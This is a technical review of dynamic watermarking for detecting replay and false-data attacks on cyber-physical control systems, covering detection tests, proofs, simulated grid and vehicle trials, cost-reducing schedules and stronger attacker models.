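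**An actuator at its limit clips the signal.** A pump already at full speed can't go faster, so the signal loses every upward push. The remaining signal has about a third of the intended variance and pushes downward by 0.4 standard deviations on average, which moves the machine off target. This error shows up in live data, without a trial replay, because the filter assumes that the actuator applied the full signal. Its predictions then don't match the genuine readings, and false alarms rise whenever the machine gets near its limit. Giving the filter the actuator's measured position fixes the false alarms, but an attacker can replay that measurement too. It is safer to shrink the signal near the limits or to put it on an actuator with room to move in both directions.

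**The random generator is predictable.** This is the worst of the four because nothing looks wrong. The genuine readings contain the signal, the false-alarm rate is right, and a trial replay of yesterday's data sets off the alarm. But anyone who can predict the next value can defeat the scheme. *Dynamic Watermarking* points out that without a private signal, a malicious sensor that knows the control rule can use its own reported readings to calculate every command the actuator receives.

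*Time Constant* (2024) describes a watermark of random delays in carrying out commands. An industrial controller generates the delays from its own clock, which is a doubtful source of secrets because anyone on the same network may know the time to within a few milliseconds. If an attacker can predict the delays, the term that would have exposed the attack becomes zero.

A generator that restarts from the same seed is even easier to beat, because the attacker needs neither a model of the machine nor knowledge of how the generator works. He starts recording at one restart and starts replaying at the next. The old and new watermarks are then identical, so e(k) − e′(k) is zero at every step and the gap dies away as if there were no watermark. Operators can find this fault by comparing the logged signal across restarts. The more general fix is a cryptographic random generator with a secret seed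 that the operator never reuses and the equipment under test cannot read.

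## Testing the readings for the signal

Even a well-chosen watermark is faint next to a machine's ordinary noise, so the time needed to detect a replay depends heavily on how the verifier tests the readings. For example, the machine with one state variable from the previous section carries a watermark of variance D = 0.1, and a replay raises its innovation variance from 2.484 to 2.688. Suppose the verifier accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%.

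### Using the secret values

The chi-squared detector uses the least information, because it ignores the values of the watermark. Over a long window of T readings from an honest machine, g is close to Gaussian with mean T and variance 2T, so a threshold of T + 2.33√(2T) gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under replay, the mean and the standard deviation of g both grow by a factor of 1.082. To miss only 5% of replays, the new mean has to lie 1.645 of the new standard deviations above the threshold:

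0.0823 T = (2.33 + 1.645 × 1.082) √(2T)

This gives T ≈ 5,000. The threshold is then 5,233, and g averages 5,411 during a replay.

The correlation test uses the secret values as well. It multiplies each innovation by the watermark value that the controller added one step earlier, and sums:

c = Σ z(k) e(k−1)

Without a replay, the innovation does not depend on e(k−1), so the products are as often positive as negative, and c stays near zero with a standard deviation of √(TSD). During a replay, every innovation includes −e(k−1) because the recording lacks the response to e(k−1), and c averages −TD. For machines with several inputs and sensors, *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) gives the covariance between the innovation and the watermark under replay as −CBD.

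The alarm sounds when c falls below −2.33√(TSD). If c scattered equally in both cases, the required number of readings would be

T = (2.33 + 1.645)² S/D ≈ 390

The replay adds a little scatter, which increases the number of readings required for the correlation test to about 410. At one reading per second, the correlation test takes 7 minutes and the chi-squared test takes 83.

The verifier can also correlate the watermark with the raw readings. This reverses the logic of the test, because the signal is present in honest data and missing from a recording. In the example, it takes about 440 readings because raw readings scatter slightly more than innovations. It also requires a less detailed model, so it may suit a verifier without a good filter for the machine.

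The gap between 5,000 and 410 readings comes from how each test treats the noise. The chi-squared test has to detect a rise in variance from 2.48 to 2.69, and everything in the innovation, including the noise, counts toward that variance. The correlation test multiplies the noise by numbers unrelated to it, so the noise mostly cancels while the missing response adds up. Ignoring M, which is small here, the chi-squared test needs about S/(2D) times as many readings as the correlation test, because its count grows in proportion to 1/D² rather than 1/D.

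| Watermark variance | Readings for the chi-squared test | Readings for the correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 470,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 260 | 100 |
| 1 | 85 | 60 |

The chi-squared test would need a watermark of variance 0.38 to match the correlation test's 410 readings. This would nearly quadruple both the watermark's variance and what it adds to the control cost. A verifier who has the secret values has little reason to use the chi-squared test alone.

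### Adding up evidence as it arrives

Both tests above work on a fixed window, and a replay that starts partway through a window often escapes until the next window ends. Naha and colleagues avoid this with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running score that the verifier updates at every reading:

s(k) = max(0, s(k−1) + log[p₁(z(k), e(k−1)) / p₀(z(k), e(k−1))])

Here p₀ is the joint probability density of the innovation and the watermark on an honest machine, and p₁ is their joint density under replay. Each reading raises the score if it looks more like a replay and lowers it if it looks more like honest data. The score therefore drifts down on an honest machine and up during a replay. The floor at zero keeps it from falling so low that a later replay would take longer to detect.

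The alarm sounds when s reaches log N₀, where N₀ is the shortest average time between false alarms that the verifier will accept. Naha and colleagues prefer this measure to a false-alarm rate per test, because a plant may run for years before anyone attacks it. For large N₀, the average delay in the worst case approaches log N₀ / κ, where κ is the score's average gain per reading under replay. With S̃ for the innovation covariance under replay and m for the number of sensors,

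κ = ½ [tr(S⁻¹S̃) − m − log(|S̃ − CBDBᵀCᵀ| / |S|)]

In the scalar example, κ is 0.0206. With N₀ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9 and the formula gives a delay of about 340 readings. If the score used only the innovations, κ would drop to 0.0016 and the delay would rise to about 4,300 readings. Using the secret values therefore shortens the delay by a factor of about 13, roughly the same factor as before.

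The threshold log N₀ is cautious. If the score is treated as a continuous random walk, a threshold of 6.9 would give about one false alarm in 50,000 readings here, not one in 1,000, with an average delay of about 290 readings. The correlation test with its 410-reading window gives a false alarm about once in 41,000 readings. So at a similar false-alarm rate, the running score detects the replay, on average, before the window fills.

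Naha and colleagues tested the method in simulation. On a linearised model of four connected water tanks, the delay rose sharply once the added control cost fell below about 0.8 (a watermark variance of 0.29 on each of the two inputs). On a smaller system, the running score performed better than the test of Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) at the same control cost.

The score's weakness is that it requires p₁. The verifier can specify p₁ for a replay, because a replay repeats the machine's own normal behaviour, but not for an unknown attack. For this reason, Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Dynamic Watermarking* rejects Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a close relative of CUSUM, for the general problem. That test also stops once it has accepted a system as honest, so an attacker can behave well until then and attack afterwards.

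### Two averages that a lying sensor cannot both satisfy

Dynamic watermarking needs no description of the attack. In its simplest form there is one input and one sensor, and an honest sensor reports the state exactly:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k)

The actuator applies u(k) = ū(k) + e(k), where ū(k) is the command that the control law computes from the reported readings. Everyone, including the sensor, may know a, b, the control law and the variances Q of the noise and D of the watermark. Only the actuator knows the values e(k). Write r(k) for what the sensor reports. The actuator computes two averages over time and checks their limits:

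average of [r(k+1) − a r(k) − b ū(k) − b e(k)]² → Q

average of [r(k+1) − a r(k) − b ū(k)]² → Q + b²D

An honest sensor passes both tests. Removing the watermark's effect from its readings leaves only the machine's noise, while keeping that effect adds the watermark's variance to the variance of the noise.

Neither check is enough by itself. With Q = 1, b = 1 and D = 0.1, the limits are 1 with the watermark removed and 1.1 with it left in. If the control law uses only the latest reading, a replay passes the check that leaves the watermark in, because the old watermark in the recording has the same variance as the new one. It fails the check that removes the current watermark, where its average is 1.2. A sensor that reports a simulation of the machine with noise of variance 0.9 passes that check with an average of 1, but fails the one that leaves the watermark in, where its average is 0.9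 instead of 1.1.

The theorem states that no sensor can beat both checks by any meaningful amount. Define the distortion f(k) as whatever the sensor adds to the machine's true noise:

f(k) = r(k+1) − a r(k) − b ū(k) − b e(k) − w(k)

For an honest sensor, f is always zero. If the reports pass both checks, the long-run average of f² is zero.

In the check with the watermark removed, the bracketed term equals f + w. Its square must average Q, and w² already averages Q, so the average of f² plus twice the average of fw must be zero. A sensor that distorts the readings therefore has to cancel part of the real noise to keep the average of the square at Q.

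The bracket with the watermark left in equals f + w + be. Subtracting one check from the other shows that the average of e(f + w) is zero. Since the watermark e and the noise w are independent, the average of ew is zero, so the average of ef must be zero too.

Now consider what the sensor knows. It sees x(k) and x(k+1), and it can compute ū(k), so it can work out the sum b e(k) + w(k) but not the two parts. Its best guess of w(k) is β[b e(k) + w(k)], where β = Q/(Q + b²D). The error of that guess is unrelated to anything the sensor can use when it chooses f. Therefore

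average of fw = β [b × average of fe + average of fw]

The average of fe is zero, and β is less than one, so the average of fw must be zero. By the first step, the average of f² is also zero. In other words, the sensor cannot cancel the noise without also cancelling some of the watermark, which the actuator would detect.

For a machine that is stable by itself (|a| < 1), the gap between the reported and the real state then also has a mean square of zero. The machine therefore performs as well as the readings indicate, apart from the small loss in performance that the watermark causes.

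The result holds for any strategy, even if the sensor knows the whole model. But it assumes that the actuator is honest and keeps e private, the network delivers messages unaltered, the model is exact, and the noise is Gaussian. For other noise distributions, *Dynamic Watermarking* requires the watermark's effect to have the same distribution as the noise. With Q = 1, the watermark must then have variance 1, which is ten times the variance in the scalar example and makes its control cost ten times as high.

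The assumption of infinite time matters most in practice. If a sensor reports false readings for one hour and correct ones from then on, the distortion has zero average power over infinite time, but an hour may be enough to burst a vessel. *Dynamic Watermarking* therefore recommends applying the checks to windows of fixed length. The guarantee is then statistical again, with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate.

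### Finite records and general machines

The version of the many-sensor theorem in which the state is observed directly requires the machine to have as many independent inputs as state variables. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) shows how the simpler test fails without such conditions. In its example, the input changes a velocity and the sensor measures a position, so a push takes two steps to reach the reading. A test that compares each innovation with the watermark from one step earlier finds no correlation, whether the readings are genuine or entirely simulated.

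To account for the delay before the watermark reaches the sensors, they compute the smallest k′ for which C(A + BL)^k′ B is not zero, and correlate the innovation with e(k − k′ − 1). If the watermark can reach the sensors, k′ is smaller than the number of state variables. Naha and colleagues correct their running score for the delay in the same way.

With this change, passing the checks again implies that the distortion has zero average power, but only for attackers who report any fixed fraction of the true signal plus the output of a simulated machine and some noise. This family includes replay-like attacks but not every strategy, so the guarantee for a general machine covers fewer attackers than the guarantee for a machine that meets the stricter conditions.

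For a finite window of ℓ readings, the 2017 paper stacks each innovation and its matching watermark value into one vector ψ and adds up the products: W = Σ ψψᵀ. On an honest machine W approximately follows a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the chi-squared distribution, with a known covariance Σ. The statistic is the negative log-likelihood of W, which, up to constants, is

(m + q + 1 − ℓ) log det W + tr(Σ⁻¹W)

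for m sensors and q inputs. The verifier takes the threshold from the Wishart distribution at the chosen false-alarm rate and repeats the test on each window. This combines a variance test and a correlation test in one number, and an attack normally shows within a window or two if the window is long enough for the watermark.

*Dynamic Watermarking* applies a likelihood test of this kind to a simulated second-order plant whose noise and watermark both have variance 1. From step 4,500, the sensor subtracts its best estimate of the real noise and adds fresh noise. The test statistic stays in its normal range until then and climbs steadily afterwards. This is an easy case because the watermark is as strong as the plant's own noise.

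The Wishart threshold is still an approximation, because consecutive innovations and a filter that has just started do not match the theory exactly. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests*, replace it with bounds that hold for every record length N. They needed this for a vehicle that switches from an accurate but attackable sensor, such as satellite positioning, to a cruder one on board whenever the test fails. They assume that all noise has a maximum size. The test compares two averages, the innovation covariance minus its expected value and the correlation with the watermark, with a threshold that shrinks as data accumulate:

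t(N) = √[(1 + ρ) c₀ log N / N]

where ρ is any positive number and c₀ depends on the machine and the noise limits. At each N, the chance that an honest machine exceeds the threshold is so small that these chances add up to a finite total. An honest system therefore raises only a finite number of false alarms over an unlimited life, whereas a test with a fixed 1% rate sounds forever.

These bounds make the test less sensitive because the constant c₀ grows with the fourth power of the largest possible innovation. In the scalar example, if the noise and the watermark are cut off at three standard deviations, that innovation is about 10, while a typical one is 1.6. The threshold then falls below the effect of a replay only after roughly 37 million readings, more than a year at one reading per second. An attack that begins late is also harder to detect, since the averages include all the honest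 data before it. At least with noise limits this loose, the bounds are probably more useful for proving that such a test exists than for setting a real alarm.

### A trial on simulated power grids

Automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to keep a grid at its target frequency. In *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control*, Huang, Satchidanandan and colleagues (2017) added a watermark to the control commands in a simulated grid with four areas and ten generators, and in a 140-node model of a network in the north-eastern United States. The watermark requires changing the control software but not the generators. It raised the variance of the commands by 0.26% and of the grid frequency by 1.73%.

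Their detector takes a sample every two seconds and computes two indicators every 30 samples. One measures the excess variance of the filter's residuals, and the other measures the correlation between the residuals and the watermark. The alarm sounds if either indicator exceeds seven times its value over an attack-free run of 1,800 samples.

A replay of the frequency readings began at minute 30, and the alarm sounded by minute 31 in both grids. In the four-area grid, the detector caught a replay of the power-flow readings between areas equally fast. Another attack fed back a distorted version of those flows to make the grid unstable, and the detector found it within a minute. An operator watching the reported frequency might have noticed nothing for about six minutes.

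Thirty samples is very few compared with the 410 in the scalar example, especially for such a weak watermark. This is probably because the detector also uses the load fluctuations of the whole grid, which cause most of the normal movement in frequency. Once the filter subtracts them, little noise remains to obscure the watermark. The loads are also fresh random inputs that an old recording cannot match, so they act as a second, much larger watermark. A real operator may not have a reading of every load every two seconds, and the detector would probably be slower without those readings. The factor of seven was set empirically, with no stated false-alarm rate, although Huang and colleagues describe a way to derive thresholds from such a rate.

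### Wind and other errors in the model

Every test so far compares the data with a model, so a machine that isn't under attack can fail because the model is wrong. Hespanhol and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on a simulated car that keeps its lane. The car measures its heading, sideways position and distance travelled 20 times per second, and its steering and acceleration have a watermark. Wind pushes the car sideways, and 90% of each gust's strength carries over to the next step.

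The simulation was run with and without an attack, and with and without wind in the test's model. When the model left out the wind, the statistics did not settle at their expected values even for a car that was not under attack, so the test could not distinguish it from an attacked one. The simulation's settings imply that the wind's long-run variance is about 1,000 times that of the noise the model allowed for.

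The remedy is to include the disturbance in the model of the machine, which engineers call the internal model principle. The designer adds the wind to the state variables, with an equation for how it persists, and the filter estimates it along with the others. The test for general machines was needed because no sensor measures the wind directly. With the wind in the model, the test again distinguished the unattacked car from the attacked one. This works only for disturbances whose behaviour the designer can describe in advance.

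Model errors can affect the chi-squared test much more than the correlation test. Suppose the scalar machine's process noise has a variance of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. The innovation variance rises by 4.6%, almost exactly the increase that triggers an alarm in the 5,000-reading chi-squared test, so that test's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 50%. The correlation test's false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.2%, because the extra noise is unrelated to the watermark.

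The correlation test depends on knowing how strongly the machine responds. If the actuator is 10% weaker than the model says, each honest innovation contains a tenth of the effect a replay would have. This raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 3% with 410 readings and about 96% with 41,000, because the threshold shrinks as data accumulate while the error stays the same size. For the same reason, a test that requires exact limits over infinite time will always reject an honest sensor if the model is slightly wrong.

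A verifier can guard against this by no longer letting the threshold shrink. If the threshold stays at half the effect of a full replay, a 10% error in the response won't cross it once the record is long enough, but a real replay still will. Measuring the response on the real machine beforehand, and again as the equipment ages, also helps.

### Matching cars to their network addresses

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing several candidates with each other. In its setting, a roadside unit has several cars in camera view and exchanges messages with all of them. If one car is about to hit an obstacle, the unit must identify which network address belongs to that car. Satellite positions are too inaccurate for cars driving close together, and drivers may not want to broadcast their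 positions.

In their scheme, each car adds small random changes to its speed and steering and sends its address, control inputs and random values to the unit. The unit then runs the two checks of dynamic watermarking on every track it observes. The track that responds to a car's random values belongs to that car.

Ko and colleagues report correct matching on a laboratory test bed with small automated vehicles and cameras, and outdoors on runways with two passenger sedans and a commercial traffic radar. The outdoor trial is valuable because the watermark had to show up in measurements from an instrument outside the car's control loop. But the trial was small, and with two cars a random guess is right half the time.

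Matching is easier than detecting a replay because the unit only has to find which track fits best. A model error that affects all cars alike therefore matters less than it would against a fixed threshold. The scheme also assumes that every car is honest. The unit knows the random values, and if a car could read another car's values in transit, it could send them under its own address and receive the warning meant for the other car.

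## Reducing what the signal costs

Most attempts to make a watermark cheaper either switch the signal off for part of the time or change how the controller produces it.

### Running the signal in bursts

Fang, Qi and colleagues propose a periodic signal in *Optimal periodic watermarking schedule for replay attack detection in cyber-physical systems* because the attacker may be absent for long stretches. They cite Stuxnet, which they say attacked for only a short period each month.

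How much a schedule saves depends on the test. For the machine with one state variable, a constant signal of variance 0.01 and a signal of variance 0.1 that runs a tenth of the time have the same average variance, and therefore the same added cost of 1.3%. The chi-squared test needs 470,000 readings with the constant signal. With bursts it needs 5,000 readings of the strong signal, which take 50,000 readings to collect, so the schedule is clearly worth having. The correlation test needs 3,900 readings with the constant signal. With bursts it needs 410 readings of the strong signal, which take 4,100 readings to collect, so the schedule doesn't help. This test depends on the signal's total energy, which a schedule doesn't change. A verifier who has the secret values can therefore cut the cost only by accepting a longer delay.

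The main weakness of bursts is that they can miss short attacks. If a 410-reading burst comes once every 4,100 readings, a 15-minute replay at one reading per second contains a whole burst only 12% of the time. The timing also has to be secret, since an attacker who knows it can restore the genuine readings whenever a burst is due.

The controller can end a burst early by applying Wald's sequential test to the correlation between the readings and the signal. When the readings are genuine, the test accepts them after about 150 readings on average, with the same error rates as the fixed window of 410. The controller can then switch the signal off.

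For replay attacks, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) cap the average number of times the controller may add the signal during normal operation and look for the policy that detects an attack soonest within that limit. The verifier keeps a running probability that an attack has begun. Under the best policy, the controller adds the signal when this probability is above one threshold, and the alarm sounds when it is above a second, higher threshold.

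The rule works less well against replays than it may appear to, because a replay gives the verifier no evidence while the signal is off. The running probability then rises only because the verifier assumes that attacks start at some average rate. If that rate is one in 100,000 per reading, a probability near zero takes about 1,000 readings to reach 1%. The assumed rate therefore determines when the verifier checks, and setting it too low delays the check too long. Event-based designs, such as that of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, typically trigger the signal from the innovations and so have the same difficulty.

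*Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) reports that its two-threshold policy greatly reduces the added control cost compared with an always-on signal, with a relatively small increase in detection delay. At the same added control cost, the policy also had shorter delays and fewer false alarms than the scheme it was compared with. These results concern attackers who invent their readings, which can look slightly wrong even with the signal off, so the reduction is probably smaller for replayed data.

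### Switching controllers as a game

Miao, Pajic and Pappas let the defender alternate between a controller that performs better but has no watermark and a secure one that adds the watermark. The defender and attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and its solution determines how often the defender uses each controller.

A single round shows the principle. Suppose a replay that goes unnoticed does 100 units of damage, a replay that the defender catches costs the attacker 300, and the secure controller catches 95% of replays. If the defender uses the secure controller in a random fraction q of rounds, the attacker's average gain from a replay is

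100 (1 − 0.95q) − 300 (0.95q) = 100 − 380q

The attacker's expected gain from a replay reaches zero at q = 0.26, so the defender can run the watermark in about a quarter of the rounds, chosen at random. This cuts the added control cost by almost three quarters. The required fraction of rounds does not depend on the signal's control cost.

The value of q depends heavily on the penalty for being caught. If there is no penalty, the formula gives a q above one, so even a permanent signal does not remove the incentive to attack. A government that sabotages a rival's plant through anonymous malware may be close to this case. The real game also runs over many rounds, and its state changes as the machine moves and alarms sound. Solving it soon takes a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues describe the resulting policy as suboptimal. *A Moving-Horizon Hybrid Stochastic Game for Secure Control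 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to several types of attack. "Moving-horizon" means that the defender looks only a limited number of steps ahead and solves the game again as time passes.

### Designing the controller and the signal together

A designer who is free to change the controller can also reduce the performance lost to an always-on signal. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* finds the best controller for a fixed signal, then the best signal for that controller, and repeats until neither changes. Each step is a convex problem, so a solver can find its optimum. The combined problem is not convex, so the final design may be only locally optimal.

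The test was a simulated three-tank chemical process with four actuators. Detection was measured by the trace term that sets how far the chi-squared sum rises under replay. This term was 3.12 with a signal of equal variance on every input, 3.18 with an optimised signal, and 3.36 when the controller was optimised too, all at about the same loss of performance. The full 8% gain requires a new controller. The signal also raised the measure of output fluctuation from 0.01 to about 111, which would be unacceptable in a real plant. The gain could be quite different at a tolerable signal strength.

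Co-design is barely worthwhile in the machine with one state variable. Weakening the feedback L from −0.54 to −0.4 improves detection by 2%, because the response to the watermark lasts longer, but raises the running cost by 0.06. Strengthening the watermark instead improves detection by about 25% for the same increase in running cost. Co-design looks more promising in machines with many inputs, or where the performance measure is not the standard LQG cost.

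### Learning the best signal while the machine runs

Every design described so far needs the matrices A, B and C, which can be hard to measure and can change as equipment ages. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns them from the system's inputs and outputs. At each step, it estimates how past watermark values show up in the readings, computes the signal and detector that would be best if the estimates were exact, and draws the next watermark value from that signal.

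The best signal usually has rank one, meaning it varies only one combination of inputs. An algorithm that uses only that combination cannot learn what the others do, so it could settle on the wrong one and never correct the mistake. The later journal version therefore lets the input approach its rank-one form slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that, at a suitable pace, the estimated parameters still converge to the true ones with probability one, and they bound the rate of convergence.

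Suppose the variance in the unused directions fades as k^(−β) after k steps. For β below one, the total energy in those directions then grows roughly as k^(1−β), and the estimation error shrinks roughly as k^(−(1−β)/2). If β is one or more, the error never shrinks at a useful rate. With β = 0.5, the error falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of readings, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as much data. A smaller β speeds up the learning but prolongs the exploration, which degrades control performance.

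The algorithm in the 2018 paper requires a stable machine (or one already stabilised by a controller), a known number of state variables and no attack during the learning phase. The last condition matters most. If someone replays old readings during learning, the algorithm will estimate that the signal has no effect, and a missing response would then look normal. An operator should therefore start the learning under independent supervision, for instance with a technician reading a gauge on the spot.

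### A trained policy for machine tools

*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) continuously adjusts the strength of the signal using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The paper calls this dynamic watermarking, but it is unrelated to the two averages of Satchidanandan and Kumar. At each step the program receives the latest reading and the detector's estimated probability that a replay is under way, then chooses the covariance of the next watermark value, up to a fixed cap. The reward falls as the signal gets larger and as the machine strays further from the path it would follow without the signal. It rises as the estimated probability moves away from 50% in either direction.

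Training takes place in a simulator built from normal operating data. In tests on an emulator of the Siemens Sinumerik 828D, a machine-tool controller, a replay began at step 600 of 1,200. The alarm came after one step in all 40 runs, and the belief reached 95% within 15 steps. These results depended heavily on the reward's weights. When training counted only the size of the signal, the average delay rose to 34 steps. When it counted only the belief, detection was immediate, but the signal was about 130 times as large.

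This test is easy because the emulator has almost no noise. The strongest watermark DynaMark chose moves the next reading by about 1,200 standard deviations of the noise, and the weakest moves it by about nine. In the machine with one state variable, a watermark of variance 0.1 moves the next reading by 0.2 standard deviations.

A physical test on a small stepper motor, of the kind used in 3D printers, had more realistic noise. The belief that a replay was under way reached certainty within five samples of its start. During normal motion the signal's variance peaked at 0.009 square millivolts, which raises the variance of the prediction error under replay by about a fifth. A signal that weak would set off the alarm on about 1.1% of replayed readings instead of the nominal 0.5%, which is too small an increase to explain detection in five samples. Probably the policy strengthened the signal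 once the replay began, or the recording did not match the motor's motion at that point, in which case the splice was partly responsible for the detection.

DynaMark beat two simpler kinds of rule. The first scales the signal in proportion to the belief, and it reacted less reliably because the belief stays near zero while the signal is weak. The second was Liu and colleagues' method, whose online version settled on signals so small that it hardly ever raised an alarm on the emulated motor. But that method used a single linear model of the whole motion cycle, while DynaMark's simulator had a separate model for each of the four motion commands, so this comparison partly reflects the quality of the models.

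DynaMark's main burden on the operator is engineering work. It needs a simulator for each process, reward weights chosen by hand, and new tuning when the process changes. Aftabi and colleagues prove that the machine's average squared deviation stays bounded with the signal added if the control loop already damps small deviations by itself.

### Replacing the added noise

Random noise is only one way to make readings unpredictable. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* adds a second feedback term to the command, computed from an old state estimate instead of the current one:

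u(k) = L x̂(k) − G x̂(k − τ(k))

The controller draws a new secret, random delay τ(k) at every step, and G is a small fixed gain. Under replay, the recording contains the response to old delays while the filter predicts the response to the current ones, so the innovations grow.

The simulation used the same three-tank process with delays between 50 and 200 steps. The LQG cost was 0.79 without any signal, 1.04 with Gaussian noise and 0.87 with the delayed term, so the added cost fell from 32% to 10%. Detection was also somewhat faster with the delayed term than with the noise, whose strength had been set to give a comparable detection rate. If this result holds in practice, it is the largest reduction in added cost among the always-on methods here, but it comes from one simulated plant and one choice of settings.

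Feeding back old estimates can make a stable machine unstable, which independent noise cannot do. The paper gives a condition on the gain and delays that is sufficient for the machine to settle, and it assumes that the system stays stable during an attack. The signal is proportional to the machine's movements, so it may be too small to detect in a machine that barely moves.

Tang, Alvergue and Gu (2015), in *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise*, detect replays without adding a watermark. They assume that commands and readings travel over a channel that adds white Gaussian noise, and that the controller is stable by itself. In normal operation, the noise added to one reading changes the next command, which moves the machine and so affects later readings. A recording replayed from the sensor's end of the channel also picks up fresh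 noise, but that noise doesn't affect later readings, because they are recorded too. This changes how the received signal's power is distributed across frequencies, and a spectral test checks for the change.

This test does not reduce control performance, but the verifier cannot increase the noise when it is too weak to be useful. An attacker who inserts the recording at the controller's end, with the old channel noise included, would leave the spectrum unchanged. Many modern links correct transmission errors and deliver the exact number the sensor sent, so the received data contains no channel noise. The test is best suited to older analogue links, as a supplement to a watermark.

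### Choosing by the delay a plant can tolerate

The choice among these methods should start from how long a replay could run before it does serious harm. If the test needs longer than that to detect a replay, switching the signal off for part of the time only delays detection further. On the machine with one state variable, a watermark of variance 0.1 takes about seven minutes to expose a replay. If a replay could wreck the machine in two minutes, the machine needs a permanent signal about five times as strong, which raises the running cost by 65%. In such cases, a better sensor, co-design or a delayed feedback term is worth the engineering effort.

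If the plant can tolerate more than about twice the length of a burst, the operator can divide time into slots half as long as the tolerable delay and place one burst at a random moment in each slot. Any replay that lasts for the full tolerable delay then contains at least one whole slot, and therefore one whole burst. With bursts of 410 readings, each with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the machine with one state variable gives:

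| Tolerable delay | One burst in every | Added running cost | False alarm about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 12% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3% | 2 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.1% | 50 days |

A weak constant signal with the same total energy per slot would cost about the same and is simpler to run. Bursts are better where the equipment doesn't respond to small signals, as happened with the valves at WADI, or where the operator wants to keep the disturbance out of delicate stages of production. Ending bursts early with a sequential test lowers the cost further. The game approach is worth considering only when someone can credibly estimate the damage and the attacker's losses.

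Online learning and trained policies are useful for machines whose response is unknown or keeps changing. They make most sense when the tolerable delay is long enough to gather data and the operator can be sure the readings are genuine while the system learns.

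## Defending against attackers who know more than a recording

A watermark exposes a replayed recording, but some attackers know more about a system than a recording contains. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) cites an insider who used his detailed knowledge of a waste system in Queensland to spill millions of litres of sewage in 2000. An outsider can gain similar knowledge by watching a machine run.

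The table ranks attackers by what they know and what they can alter. In the "basic scheme", the controller adds an independent watermark, and a test uses the secret values.

| What the attacker has | Does the basic scheme work? |
|---|---|
| A recording | Yes |
| A recording and a rough model of the machine | Yes |
| A full model, and control of the readings only | Yes |
| A full model, and control of both readings and commands | No |
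| A full model, and sight of the signal in time to use it | No |

### Attackers who cannot see the signal

An attacker might invent readings from a rough model instead of replaying old ones. Like a recording, these readings lack the response to the current watermark, however good the model is, so the correlation test still needs about 410 readings to detect the attack in the machine with one state variable. The attacker could hide the correlation under extra noise, but this would raise the variance of the innovations, and the chi-squared test would detect the attack.

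*Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) extends the 2017 test of Hespanhol and colleagues to machines whose matrices change over time, such as a car that speeds up and slows down. The normal size of the innovations changes too, so the statistic from a fixed test rises and falls even without an attack. The paper corrects this by rescaling each innovation by its expected size at that moment.

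In simulated drives along a set route, the rescaled statistic stayed level, and the test quickly detected an attacker who replaced the readings with a simulation. The test used a window of 20 readings, or one second of driving. Its threshold allowed up to one false alarm every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour, which is far too many for a real car. Rescaling doesn't require a stronger signal, but the designer must know the expected size of the innovations at every moment. Porter and colleagues suggest estimating it by averaging many runs, which is easier for a repeated manoeuvre than for ordinary traffic.

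Even a full model of the system doesn't help an attacker who controls only the sensor readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* shows that, in this case, colluding sensors cannot add distortion of any lasting power while the watermark stays private.

A watermark doesn't help against an attacker who can also push the machine, if the machine is linear and he knows its model. The effect of his push adds to everything else, so he can calculate it and subtract it from the genuine readings. The readings then have exactly the distribution they would have had without him, and Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017) note in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* that the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The altered readings still contain the machine's response to the watermark. This shows that they come from the live machine, but not that the defender's commands are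 the only ones acting on it.

This kind of attacker depends on the accuracy of his model. Weerakkody and Sinopoli point out that if the machine is unstable on its own, the attacker's cancellation errors may grow over time.

### When the attacker sees the signal

An attacker who learns the secret values and can reproduce their effect on the sensor readings can add that effect to the false readings, and the innovations then look normal.

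Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, tested watermark detection against two kinds of attacker on a simplified model of a chemical plant with seven state variables. They measured the share of time steps during an attack on which the chi-squared alarm sounded. The median over 500 simulations was above 0.9 when the attacker had only a recording. It fell to about 0.2 when the attacker also eavesdropped on the commands and used them to estimate the watermark signal and its effect.

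Commands sent over the network contain the watermark. An attacker who sees the commands and the sensor readings and knows the controller can calculate the ordinary command L x̂(k) and subtract it to recover the watermark. The easiest fix is probably to generate the watermark at the actuator, as *Dynamic Watermarking* does, so that it never crosses the network. This requires a trusted device at the actuator that either runs the tests itself or shares a secret seed with whoever does. Encrypting the commands also hides the watermark, but only from someone without the keys.

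If the attacker does see the signal, the defender can still rely on two things, one of which is speed. If the attacker learns each value one reading too late, the correlation test still needs about 410 readings, because it pairs each innovation with the value from one step earlier. But in a machine where the signal takes several readings to reach the sensor, the attacker has that time to respond too.

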